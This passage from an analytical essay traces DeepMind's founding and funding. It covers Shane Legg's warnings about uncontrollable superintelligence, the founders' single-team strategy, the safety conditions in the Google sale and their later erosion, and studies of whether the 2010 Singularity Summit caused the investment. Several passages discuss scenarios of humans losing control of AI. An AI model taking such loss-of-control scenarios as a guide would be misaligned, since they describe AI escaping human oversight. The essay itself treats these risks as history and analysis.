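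His point about power follows from his definition of intelligence. A machine with an extreme ability to achieve goals could achieve almost any goal, even if people tried to stop it. The definition doesn't specify the goal, so it gives no reason to expect that the goal would be good for people.

Legg wrote the phrase about absolute power two years before he had a company to promote, so it is better evidence of his own opinion than most of what founders say. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject for newcomers, wrongly presents it as something he said in interviews.

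His most detailed warning before the Summit was the London lecture of 31 October 2009. The UK Transhumanist Association, a group interested in using technology to overcome human limits, organised the free event at Birkbeck College, according to the listings site The Lecture List. According to Wood, Legg spent about 100 minutes on progress in machine learning and then turned to the brain. He finished with a slide called "the Halloween Scenario", set in the early 2020s.

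Legg assumed that by then desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. A program that was almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with unpredictable results.

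The danger in this scenario comes from the size of the jump. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, that is twenty years of ordinary progress, and the program would get it all at once. Legg's last point was that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

He had asked several researchers whether science would understand the brain's reward learning before 2020, and they typically said it would, well before then. This was weak evidence, because people who work on a problem are often too hopeful about it. MC-AIXI, the program he apparently tested for his Summit talk, was firmer evidence, since it had already learned to play noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without being given a strategy.

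Mallaby told Ferriss that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He probably means the Halloween lecture, since that lecture and the one he describes were both on video, and in both Legg turned from AI's progress to its dangers near the end. But Mallaby says Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, while Wood's notes give the early 2020s and do not mention Hassabis.

In the video Mallaby describes, Legg smiles as he talks about machines that people can't control. When someone in the audience objects that he has offered no remedy, Legg repeats the question, "How do we stop it?", almost giggling. Mallaby thinks people laugh because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate. Legg may also have laughed because he had no answer. If this was the Halloween lecture, he effectively admitted on his closing slide that nobody would have an answer in time.

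Legg returned to the subject in 2011, the year of DeepMind's first large investment, when a member of the Less Wrong forum was emailing experts a set of questions about AI risk. His main answers were as follows:

| Question | Legg's answer |
|---|---|
| When is human-level AI 10%, 50% and 90% likely? | 2018, 2028 and 2050 |
| How likely is human extinction if people build AI badly? | Within about a year of human-level AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
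| Could a human-level AI quickly make itself far more intelligent? | Its human builders would probably improve it first, and after that nobody knows |
| Does the problem need more money? | Much more, but the bigger obstacle is cultural |
| How does AI compare with other risks? | It is the greatest risk this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind |

Legg gave the 5% to 50% range in answer to a question about badly built AI. People often quote it as his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, but his overall estimate could have been much lower. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

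The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they tried to build AGI. Legg thought this was a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could do some useful theoretical work but could not get far in making such an AI safe. This argument gave people worried about AI risk a reason to start an AGI company. One reader objected that understanding AGI does not require building it, since researchers could study possible designs and check that they were safe before trying any of them.

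Legg's last answer is the most awkward for a founder of DeepMind. The interviewer asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was less than five years away. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and use what it learned in one game to play another. DeepMind was working on game-playing programs of this kind at the time, so Legg was trying to reach a milestone that he would have taken as a warning.

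### Hassabis and the single team

It is harder to tell what Hassabis thought about the danger in 2010. He gave no warning in the interview he recorded before the Summit. Mallaby's biography, as quoted by Millicosm, judges that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". That fits with Hassabis having wanted to build AI from about the age of 17, long before he had any known link with the Institute.

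But Mallaby also says that Hassabis shared one of that crowd's assumptions, that the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", here meaning a single project that reaches AGI well ahead of everyone else. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on creating superintelligence safely. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, and people sometimes compared it to the Manhattan Project.

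The other model was *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens. Hassabis read it when he was about 30, a few years before he met Legg. He told Mallaby to read it before one of their first interviews, and said he had given it to his wife so she would understand him better. Mallaby was surprised that anyone would admit to seeing himself that way, especially to his biographer.

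The case for a single team depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Suppose a careful team needs ten years to build AGI and two more to make it safe. If the nearest rival is five years behind, the team has time for the safety work. If the rival is one year behind and skips that work, it finishes first, and the careful team's precautions don't protect anyone from the rival's AGI. The plan therefore needs a lead longer than the safety work takes, and nobody knew how long that work would take.

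A founder who believes this can treat the danger as a reason to go faster, because each month of lead over a rival is another month to work on safety. He has to trust his own team more than he would trust its competitors. He also has to raise money without persuading rich people to build AGI themselves. That is difficult because he can't pitch to investors in secret for three years, even if a secluded laboratory can keep its research secret.

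Legg had been sceptical of a similar plan. In a blog post from before DeepMind, he criticised the Singularity Institute for giving the impression that the only safe approach was a single, centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct design. He thought that betting on one highly constrained project meant almost certain failure. He wanted the Institute to act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

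In an undated comment, Legg said his aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because he thought it was likely to be the one that mattered. The two founders thus agreed that the first AGI would be decisive, even if they had started with different ideas about how many teams should try to build it. Legg put most of his effort behind one team when he started a company with Hassabis.

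### What the investors were worried about

Hagey writes in her biography of Altman that DeepMind's founders told investors from the start that they were aiming at AGI, though they feared it. Their openness about the goal is well documented, because it was their whole pitch, but it is less clear how much they told investors about the fear. In Metz's account of the meeting with Thiel, the founders talked about the brain, games and computing power, and he reports no warnings from them.

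Thiel must have known about the concerns over AI before he invested in DeepMind, because he had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for five years and warning people about AI was a large part of its work. That doesn't mean he invested because of the danger. The motive on record is his taste for contrarian bets, and he lost interest once DeepMind no longer looked like one. An investor who was mainly worried about AI would have had more reason to stay close to the company as the technology improved.

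Nosek's motive was his faith in Hassabis. When describing Nosek's part in the investment to Ferriss, Mallaby talked at length about enthusiasm and loyalty and did not mention fear of AI. Nosek may have worried privately, but it would have been hard to tell from his behavior.

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call on 10 May 2011 in which Tallinn discussed the Institute with GiveWell's co-founder. Tallinn said that the Institute's most important contribution, by far, was to point out the problem of Friendly AI, and that it was the first group to bring it to his attention. He had also talked to AI developers and found that they weren't necessarily aware of the problem. He joined DeepMind's board seven months after the call. This document is much better evidence than a later recollection, because Tallinn did not yet have a record as an AI investor to defend.

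Musk was also worried after talking with Hassabis about Mars, but his investment may have backfired. According to Millicosm, he boasted about DeepMind to Larry Page, which may have helped prompt the purchase that Musk then tried to stop.

A sceptical reviewer of Mallaby's biography argues in The Critic, a British magazine, that superintelligence was a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Page and others made it mainstream. This is a plausible account of how the idea spread. But DeepMind's first large sum came from a firm that had other reasons to invest, and the investors with documented concerns about AI risk came later and put in less money.

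### No safety terms in the rounds

No published account of DeepMind's three funding rounds mentions a safety condition. Mallaby describes the arguments inside Founders Fund in some detail, and he reports that the partners demanded a product.

Such a condition would have been easy to write. Investors in a British start-up usually sign a shareholders' agreement that lists decisions the company can't take without their consent, such as selling the business or issuing more shares. A worried investor could have added, for example, the release of a system above some level of ability. The founders could also have created a special share whose holder could block a sale to a buyer who would not accept safety rules.

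Investment agreements are normally private, so a safety term could have existed without outsiders knowing, but this is unlikely. Tallinn has spoken openly about his doubts over his AI investments and would have had good reason to mention a safety condition if he had won one. The founders also had to ask Google for protections in 2014, which suggests the company had none to carry over.

As a director, Tallinn could raise AI risk without a written term giving him that right, but he lost that influence when he left the board on the day of the sale.

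### The conditions of the sale

Metz and colleagues report in the New York Times that DeepMind's founders set two conditions for Google. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI the company built. The promise of an ethics board became public within days of the sale and was soon the best-known fact about the sale after the price.

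Facebook offered more money than Google, according to Millicosm, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also rejected Musk's attempted bid. Reports conflict on whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more independence. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The safety conditions were part of the deal, but they do not seem to have determined who bought the company.

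The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know how long the conditions were meant to last or who could enforce them. Enforcement would have been difficult in any case. If a company breaks a promise it made in an acquisition, the sellers can sue, but a court normally awards them only the money they lost as a result. A former shareholder who has already been paid loses no money if the buyer later sells AI to an army. The founders' remaining leverage was the threat to resign, which works best while the buyer can't replace them.

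Legg did not explain the arrangement in public. After the sale, the forum member who had questioned him in 2011 wanted to ask him about the ethics board and whether his views on AI risk had changed. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media at the time.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board held its only meeting in 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk as host. Hassabis, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, according to Isaacson's biography of Musk. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk left thinking the whole thing was worthless.

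In December of that year, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory that would compete with DeepMind. Hassabis was furious. In the passage Millicosm quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited the two men in good faith, and that they used what they heard of DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him". Mallaby writes that, for people who believed in a single careful team, the founding of OpenAI was like the Fall in the Bible.

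This is mostly Hassabis's side of the story. Altman had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in a May 2015 email, which later came out in a lawsuit between them. He wrote that if someone was going to build AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk already distrusted Page, so he would probably have backed a rival to DeepMind whatever he heard at the SpaceX meeting, though the meeting may have helped him plan the rival.

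The board's members had to understand AI and see DeepMind's plans to judge its work. Hassabis had chosen people who were also rich enough to start a competitor, and apparently nothing in the arrangement stopped them from doing so. Academics would have been less likely to start one, but Google would have found them easier to ignore.

OpenAI's founders said they were starting a laboratory because AGI was too dangerous to leave to someone else, the same reason Hassabis had given for wanting to be first. Once two well-funded groups believed this, neither had the long lead that the single-team plan required. The pressure increased after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months later.

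Mallaby leans toward the view that a race was inevitable. Millicosm isn't convinced, and points out that hostile countries agreed to limit nuclear weapons. The reviewer thinks Musk and Altman started the race for reasons that had little to do with China, the rival American AI companies usually cite when explaining why they can't slow down.

### The attempt to become independent

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders looked for protection that did not depend on an outside committee. They spent years negotiating with Google over a new legal structure for DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one idea was a structure common among non-profits, because the founders thought no single corporation should control powerful AI.

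Charities in Britain are often companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can own it for profit or sell it. Its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails, and its directors must follow the purposes in its constitution. If DeepMind had taken this form, Google could have funded the research and licensed the results, but it could not have ordered the directors to drop a safety rule written into the constitution.

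According to Millicosm, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but he lacked the political skill to get what he wanted. There was also considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, by then Google's chief executive. Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, better understood what AI might become, but they were no longer active enough in the company to settle the matter.

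Google had little reason to agree to independence for DeepMind. It already owned the company and was covering its large losses, £477 million in 2019 alone. Independence would have meant paying the same bills for less control. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not easily find that much money elsewhere. Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

This was the clearest drawback of agreeing to the sale before settling how DeepMind would govern itself. In January 2014 the founders had leverage, because Google needed them and their fellow shareholders to agree to the sale. Seven years later, they were employees asking for something their employer was free to refuse.

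### What became of the promises

The military condition lasted longer than the oversight board. In 2018, after its staff protested over a Pentagon project, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons across the whole company. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, explained the change in a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

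By then the original condition would have been hard to apply. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, and the combined group, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models that Google uses in most of its products. A ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would now cover nearly all the advanced AI that Google could sell to an army.

On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal, according to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026).

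Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months arguing for stronger restrictions and then resigned. He objected that the agreement had no safeguards against killer robots or mass surveillance by AI. Turner reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". They had changed since 2018, and the later version no longer contained the promise Turner cared about, though Hassabis's statement may be true if he meant since the 2025 revision.

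More people left in the autumn. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) says the BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were preparing to. Liguori was concerned about how armies use AI now rather than about a future superintelligence, though the founders had asked Google for protection against both.

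There is no sign that the condition in the 2014 contract restrained Google in 2026. The public arguments were about Google's own principles and the terms of the new deal, and the staff who objected had to rely on petitions, private lobbying and resignation. However, supplying AI for classified networks is not the same as building weapons, and nobody outside Google can show that it has broken the contract without the text.

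Legg and Hassabis still talk about the danger of AI. In September 2026 they and Manyika became directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their opening essay lists the loss of control over self-improving systems among the risks. Legg told the Financial Times that AI's abilities must not advance faster than safety controls, and that a call by the head of Anthropic to slow the release of new models was "worth considering". The Institute can publish that opinion but cannot act on it, and it tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

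## How much the conference explains

By the time Hassabis and Legg reached San Francisco in August 2010, they had already met, agreed on a plan and chosen the investor they wanted. They had not yet secured a large investment in London, so the Summit may still have made the difference. Its importance depends on what they gained there that they couldn't have got elsewhere.

Mallaby offered a useful way to think about this when Ferriss asked him how Britain could produce more start-ups. He said that a start-up scene circulates money, people and ideas, and that each new combination of the three is a company. Most fail, but if money, people and ideas circulate fast enough, a few do very well. He complained that they circulate too slowly in Britain, where a start-up with nine months of cash left may find that the people it wants to hire can't leave their old employers for six.

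DeepMind's founders had already met and settled on their idea in London, but they still needed money. The Summit could have helped them find it. It gathered people with an unusual aim, gave them access to a rich patron, let someone he trusted vouch for them, and gave both sides a shared vocabulary.

### A crowd with an unusual aim

A conference on an unusual subject is most useful to people who don't know whom they are looking for. The best measurement of this effect comes from Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They worked with Harvard Medical School, which was offering $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three identical evening events in early 2012.

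The experimenters randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms, four on each evening. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all the participants. Any difference between pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms therefore came from meeting in person.

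Two researchers in the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two in different rooms. The effect was strongest for people who worked in the same clinical area. It is large for 90 minutes, but the evidence is only moderately strong, since the result is significant at the 5% or the 10% level depending on the statistical model.

The effect was tiny in absolute terms. With about 33 people in each room, the events put roughly 6,500 pairs together, so the extra 0.12% amounts to about eight collaborations. Most people who meet at a conference, even one on their own subject, never collaborate.

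Hassabis and Legg had picked out Thiel long before they travelled to the Summit, so they did not need a chance meeting. The unusual audience probably made the weekend more pleasant and their talks easier to give, but it explains little of the investment. It would explain more if the founders had met each other there, or had come across an investor they had never heard of.

### Access to a patron

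Access was a more serious problem. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. Firms that specialised in young companies considered 119 companies for each investment they made. They met the managers of 34, discussed 11 with their partners, and offered terms to one or two.

On these averages, a young company that got a meeting had a 1 in 34 chance of an investment, compared with 1 in 119 for one merely under consideration. This is partly because investors choose to meet the more promising companies. But founders also need a meeting to persuade an investor, and DeepMind especially needed to explain itself in person because it had no product, no customers and a goal that most experts thought was hopeless.

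*Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship* (Howell and Nanda, 2024) comes closest to measuring what access is worth. Howell and Nanda studied 964 students who entered Harvard Business School's start-up competition between 2000 and 2015. In the first round, each team pitched and answered questions for about 15 minutes before a panel of roughly six judges. Just over half the judges were venture capitalists, but their number varied more or less randomly across panels.

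Each additional venture capitalist on the panel raised a male student's chance of later starting a company with venture funding by about 17%. About 13% of the men did so overall, so the increase was roughly two percentage points. Extra lawyers, executives or academics on the panel made no difference. The judges rarely invested in the students' companies, and Howell and Nanda conclude that the benefit came through the investors' networks.

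Women got no benefit from meeting more investors. In a follow-up survey, men were nearly twice as likely as women to have contacted investors after the competition, and some women were unsure whether doing so was appropriate. The researchers can't rule out other explanations, but the result suggests that access mainly helps people who are ready to use it. Hassabis, who had prepared for months for one minute with Thiel, was an extreme example.

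The founders got access to Thiel at his party. He wasn't speaking at the Summit that year, and its programme did not include pitches to investors. The founders were probably invited to the party because they were speaking at the Summit, since two researchers from London with no record in Silicon Valley would hardly have been on the guest list otherwise. Of everything they got from the weekend, access to Thiel would have been the hardest to arrange by themselves from London.

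### Someone to vouch for them

Investors also rely on people they know to tell them which founders are worth meeting. Gompers and colleagues asked the firms in their survey where their investments of the past year had come from:

| Source of the investment | Share |
|---|---|
| The investors' professional networks | 31% |
| The investors' own search for companies | 28% |
| Referral by another investor | 20% |
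| Approach by the company's managers | 10% |
| Referral by a company already in the portfolio | 8% |
| Analysis of data on many companies | 2% |

Nearly 60% of the investments came through somebody the investors knew. Only 10% came from founders who approached a firm without a connection, or 12% at firms that specialised in young companies. On the face of it, Yudkowsky's introduction gave Hassabis and Legg a much better route to investment than approaching a firm without one.

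The table can't show whether an introduction improves a company's chances, because it covers only completed deals. If 60% of the companies that investors considered also came through their contacts, a company with an introduction would have no better chance than one without. The survey doesn't report how many companies investors rejected from each source. It does show that firms with many successful companies found their deals in much the same ways as firms with few. Gompers and colleagues suggest that the type of source may matter less than people claim, or that the better firms have better contacts.

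Yudkowsky was also an unusual contact. Thiel had supported his work for years, but Yudkowsky had no record of picking successful companies, and an introduction at a party is much weaker than a recommendation to invest. The introduction got the founders a conversation with Thiel. He and his partners then spent weeks questioning them, so they did not have to rely on Yudkowsky's judgment.

### A shared vocabulary

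A conference can also spread ideas among people who never work together. De Leon and McQuillin estimated this effect by studying a political science conference that organisers cancelled in 2012 because of a hurricane. Using data on 29,142 articles, they found that presenting an article at the conference made it five percentage points more likely to be cited within four years.

There is no sign that Thiel learned anything from the two talks in August 2010, or even heard them. By then he had funded the Institute's work for nearly five years, helped to start the Summit and spoken at it three times, so he already knew the vocabulary. Hassabis and Legg could tell him they were building an AGI and go straight on to how. His familiarity with the subject came from years of contact with Yudkowsky and his colleagues, and it would have been just as useful to them in September 2010 or in another city.

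Not every investor needed to share the founders' vocabulary. Gammon described AGI in religious terms of his own, and Solina Chau had no known connection to the Institute, though by the time she invested DeepMind had working programs to show her. A shared vocabulary was most useful in 2010, when the founders could only describe what they planned to build.

### What the experiments say about a single meeting

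Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, used the same cancelled conference to find out how many collaborations a meeting creates. The American Political Science Association was due to meet in New Orleans on 30 August 2012 but cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice. It had already published the programme, so the researchers knew who would have been there. They compared these people's later work with that of people at earlier meetings, and used a similar conference in the Midwest to account for general changes between years.

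The cancellation made participants about 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme. By a simpler calculation, it prevented 76 pairs of co-authors from forming. The decline was among people from different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet.

These results can be turned into a rough answer to the question people ask about DeepMind, which is whether it would have happened anyway. Take the Harvard scientists. Among 10,000 pairs in the same room, 28 applied for a grant together, and about 16 would have done so without sharing a room. The other 12, or 43%, owed their collaboration to the evening. The same reasoning gives a figure for each study:

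| Study | Encounter | Measured effect | Successes owed to the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Two scientists share a room for 90 minutes | 75% more likely to apply for a grant together | 43% |
| Campos and colleagues | A large conference takes place | 16% less likely to write with another participant if the organisers cancel | 16% |
| Howell and Nanda | A male student pitches to one more venture capitalist | 17% more likely to start a company with venture funding | 15% |

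The last column assumes that an encounter never prevents a success. If it sometimes does, the true share is higher. Even so, in all three studies many of the people who succeeded after an encounter, and probably most, would have succeeded without it, though most of them could presumably still tell a true and vivid story about the day they met.

None of these percentages is the probability that DeepMind owed its funding to the Summit. Harvard's scientists had hundreds of possible partners for a small grant, while Hassabis and Legg had very few possible patrons, so missing one would have hurt them more. That makes the Summit more important than the studies imply. But the scientists met by chance, whereas the founders had gone looking for Thiel and would have kept looking if they had missed him in August, which makes the Summit less important.

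The studies do apply more generally. They show that short meetings in person can lead to large commitments, even among people who could easily have looked each other up, which makes it quite believable that a few minutes at a party mattered. They also show that such meetings usually come to nothing, so the Summit can't have been a reliable way to fund a company.

### Vicarious and Halcyon Molecular

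We can also judge the Summit's role by looking at similar companies that the same investors backed. The closest match is Vicarious, which Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded in California in 2010. George had helped to start Numenta, which based its software on a theory of the brain's outer layer, and Vicarious also hoped to reach human-level AI by learning from the brain. Thiel was among its first backers. The press reported the investment in February 2011, the same month as DeepMind's Series A.

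Vicarious did not need the Summit to reach Thiel. Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a temporary post for someone the firm hopes will start a company. George spoke at the Summit in October 2011, after the company had been funded.

Halcyon Molecular was an equally ambitious biotechnology company. The brothers William and Michael Andregg wanted to read whole human genomes quickly and cheaply by looking at long strands of DNA through an electron microscope, and ultimately to conquer disease and ageing. They met Luke Nosek by accident in March 2008 (Hodgkinson, 2011, *Silicon Valley*).

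The Andreggs had borrowed money to fly to California for an appointment at a Berkeley laboratory. Their contact postponed it, and a friend happened to be driving to Monterey for the first meeting of BIL, an informal offshoot of the TED conference. Nosek was there because he had missed the deadline to apply to TED when his web browser crashed. They talked for 20 minutes before Michael Andregg found out who Nosek was. Founders Fund invested $500,000 that year.

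| Company | Aim | Route to Founders Fund | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AGI, learning from the brain | Summit and Thiel's party, August 2010 | Google bought it in 2014 |
| Vicarious | AGI, learning from the brain | Phoenix's earlier post at the firm | Alphabet bought it in 2022 |
| Halcyon Molecular | Cheap genome sequencing | Chance meeting with Nosek at BIL, March 2008 | Closed in 2012 |

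Founders Fund had several ways to find unusual founders. Nosek went to small gatherings, followed up promising conversations and visited people's laboratories. Thiel's side of the firm was looking at an AGI company that had no connection to the Summit. If Hassabis and Legg had not attended that August, San Francisco would still have had two investors who were keen to back companies like theirs.

Halcyon also shows that these routes are a poor guide to a company's prospects. In August 2010, the month of DeepMind's pitch, Halcyon got another $20.5 million, about ten times DeepMind's first investment. Hodgkinson credits the money to Elon Musk. Halcyon had around 50 staff and equipment, and anyone comparing the two companies then would probably have preferred Halcyon. It closed two years later without bringing a sequencing machine to market.

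Vicarious lasted longer but never became a leader in AI. When Alphabet bought it in 2022, its robotics staff went to Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and its researchers, including George, joined DeepMind.

### The speakers who got no money

The 2010 Summit had 20 talks, and Hassabis and Legg are the only speakers known to have got start-up funding from Thiel as a result of speaking there. Most of the speakers, including James Randi and an expert on parrots, weren't looking for funding, which partly explains the low number.

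Ben Goertzel is a fairer comparison. He had been trying to get AGI research funded for more than a decade, spoke regularly at the Summit and knew the vocabulary better than almost anyone. Yet his OpenCog project remained a small open-source effort, and Thiel's firm did not put millions into it.

There are several possible reasons why Goertzel did not get similar funding. Yudkowsky disagreed with him about safety and may not have recommended him. OpenCog was not a company that an investor could easily buy half of, and Goertzel's earlier start-up, Webmind, had failed. But the Summit offered Goertzel at least as much as it offered Hassabis, so the founders themselves made a good deal of the difference.

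People who know only how DeepMind turned out tend to start with its success, look back for something striking in its history and treat that as the cause. An angel investor does this in a post on his blog, Tremendous, about the investors who turned Hassabis down. He looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year and admits that he would have passed on DeepMind too, because it had no product, revenue or path to revenue. But he notes that Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, and decides to ask all founders from now on which achievement they are proudest of.

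DeepMind is little evidence that this is a good question, though it may be one. To test the rule, the blogger would need to know how many former prodigies start companies that fail, and how many successful founders were never exceptional at anything before. Testing the claim about the Summit would similarly require counting the founders who attended and got no funding, and those who got funding without attending. Nobody seems to have done this, and even the few cases known here include an AGI company that raised money without the Summit and an AGI researcher who spoke there repeatedly but didn't raise any.

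### If they had missed the Summit

If Hassabis and Legg had not been on the programme in 2010, they would still have wanted to reach Thiel. Legg had known of Yudkowsky for ten years and could have written to him, explained the plan and asked for an introduction. Yudkowsky's reason for helping at the party, whatever it was, would probably have applied to an email as well. Thiel might have taken longer to reply, but his investment in Vicarious shows that he was still interested in the subject.

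The founders also had other possible patrons. Gammon was interested in 2010, and Tallinn, who was becoming active in the same circle, invested about a year later. Campos and colleagues found some evidence that political scientists whose conference was cancelled likewise found other collaborators. The cancellation had no clear effect on how many papers they published, and they seem to have written slightly more with people who had not been on the programme. The replacements may have been less suitable, however. Papers by co-authors who had both been due at the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked, on average, five places lower than papers by people who had met at a conference that went ahead.

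The first argument on the other side is that investors turned the company down. "Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis said later, according to Tremendous, which doesn't give a source for the remark. The remark fits his other recollections. The British venture capitalists who were confused by the company in the summer of 2010 would have been just as confused in the autumn. Gammon apparently had too little money to pay for years of research, and Tallinn's eventual stake was small.

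A first investor also brings in others. Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, and Suleyman used the names of DeepMind's backers to attract more investors. Without Founders Fund, the founders would not have had its $2 million and probably some of the money that followed.

A delay in funding could have done as much harm as a refusal. DeepMind had about two years to hire researchers before the image-recognition result of 2012 set off a competition for them. If it had started in 2013, it would have been bidding against Google and Facebook with almost no money. Hassabis and Legg might well have joined one of those companies as employees, in which case there would have been no London laboratory to buy.

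If Legg and Hassabis had missed the Summit, they would probably have lost months rather than the company. They knew whom they wanted to meet, they had a mutual acquaintance, and the investor was looking for companies to fund. Their position would have been far worse if the Institute had never existed, because they would have needed to find a rich person who already took AGI seriously when hardly anyone outside the Institute's circle did. The Summit largely explains when they met the investor, but the five years before it contributed more to the funding.

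### From DeepMind to OpenAI

WIRED's headline made the much larger claim that Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky launched the AI revolution. The argument would be that Yudkowsky interested Thiel in AGI, and Thiel's firm funded DeepMind. Google then bought DeepMind, which alarmed Musk, and he and Altman started OpenAI in response. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention.

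The link from DeepMind to OpenAI is the strongest part of this account, since Musk and Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had excellent AI researchers, but it would not have owned a company that openly intended to build AGI. Musk and Altman would have had less to fear and might not have founded OpenAI in 2015.

Thiel was also connected with OpenAI more directly. He and Altman became close after Altman sold his start-up, Loopt, in 2012, and Thiel supplied most of the $21 million for Altman's first investment fund, Hydrazine Capital. Thiel argued to Altman that technological progress had stalled almost everywhere outside computing. This encouraged Altman to look for more ambitious projects than phone apps, and AI was an obvious candidate. When OpenAI was announced in December 2015, a group of people and companies that included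 Thiel had pledged it $1 billion, though it received only a fraction of that in donations.

But Altman did not need Thiel to tell him about AI, which he had studied at Stanford. In early 2015 he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the second part of the post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's ideas were reaching Altman through books and people other than Thiel.

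Thiel seems to have recognised this. According to Hagey's biography, he warned Altman at a dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had convinced half of OpenAI's staff that AI was dangerous. Days later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within the week. If Thiel was even partly right, Yudkowsky had more influence through what OpenAI's researchers had read than through his introductions to investors.

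The case for the conference's importance is weakest on the technology. The image-recognition program that won over the field in 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, which owed nothing to Thiel or Yudkowsky. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students on that project, became OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2017 a Google team outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Both advances depended on fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

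Without Thiel's friendship with Yudkowsky, some large company would almost certainly still have built powerful language models, perhaps a few years later. The friendship had more influence on who led the field and how they described their work. It helped to fund DeepMind, the first well-financed company that set out to build AGI, and fear of DeepMind's new owner, Google, helped to create the second, OpenAI. Without these two companies, Google and its competitors might have developed much the same methods in the 2010s as improvements to search, translation and advertising, with far less talk of superintelligence.
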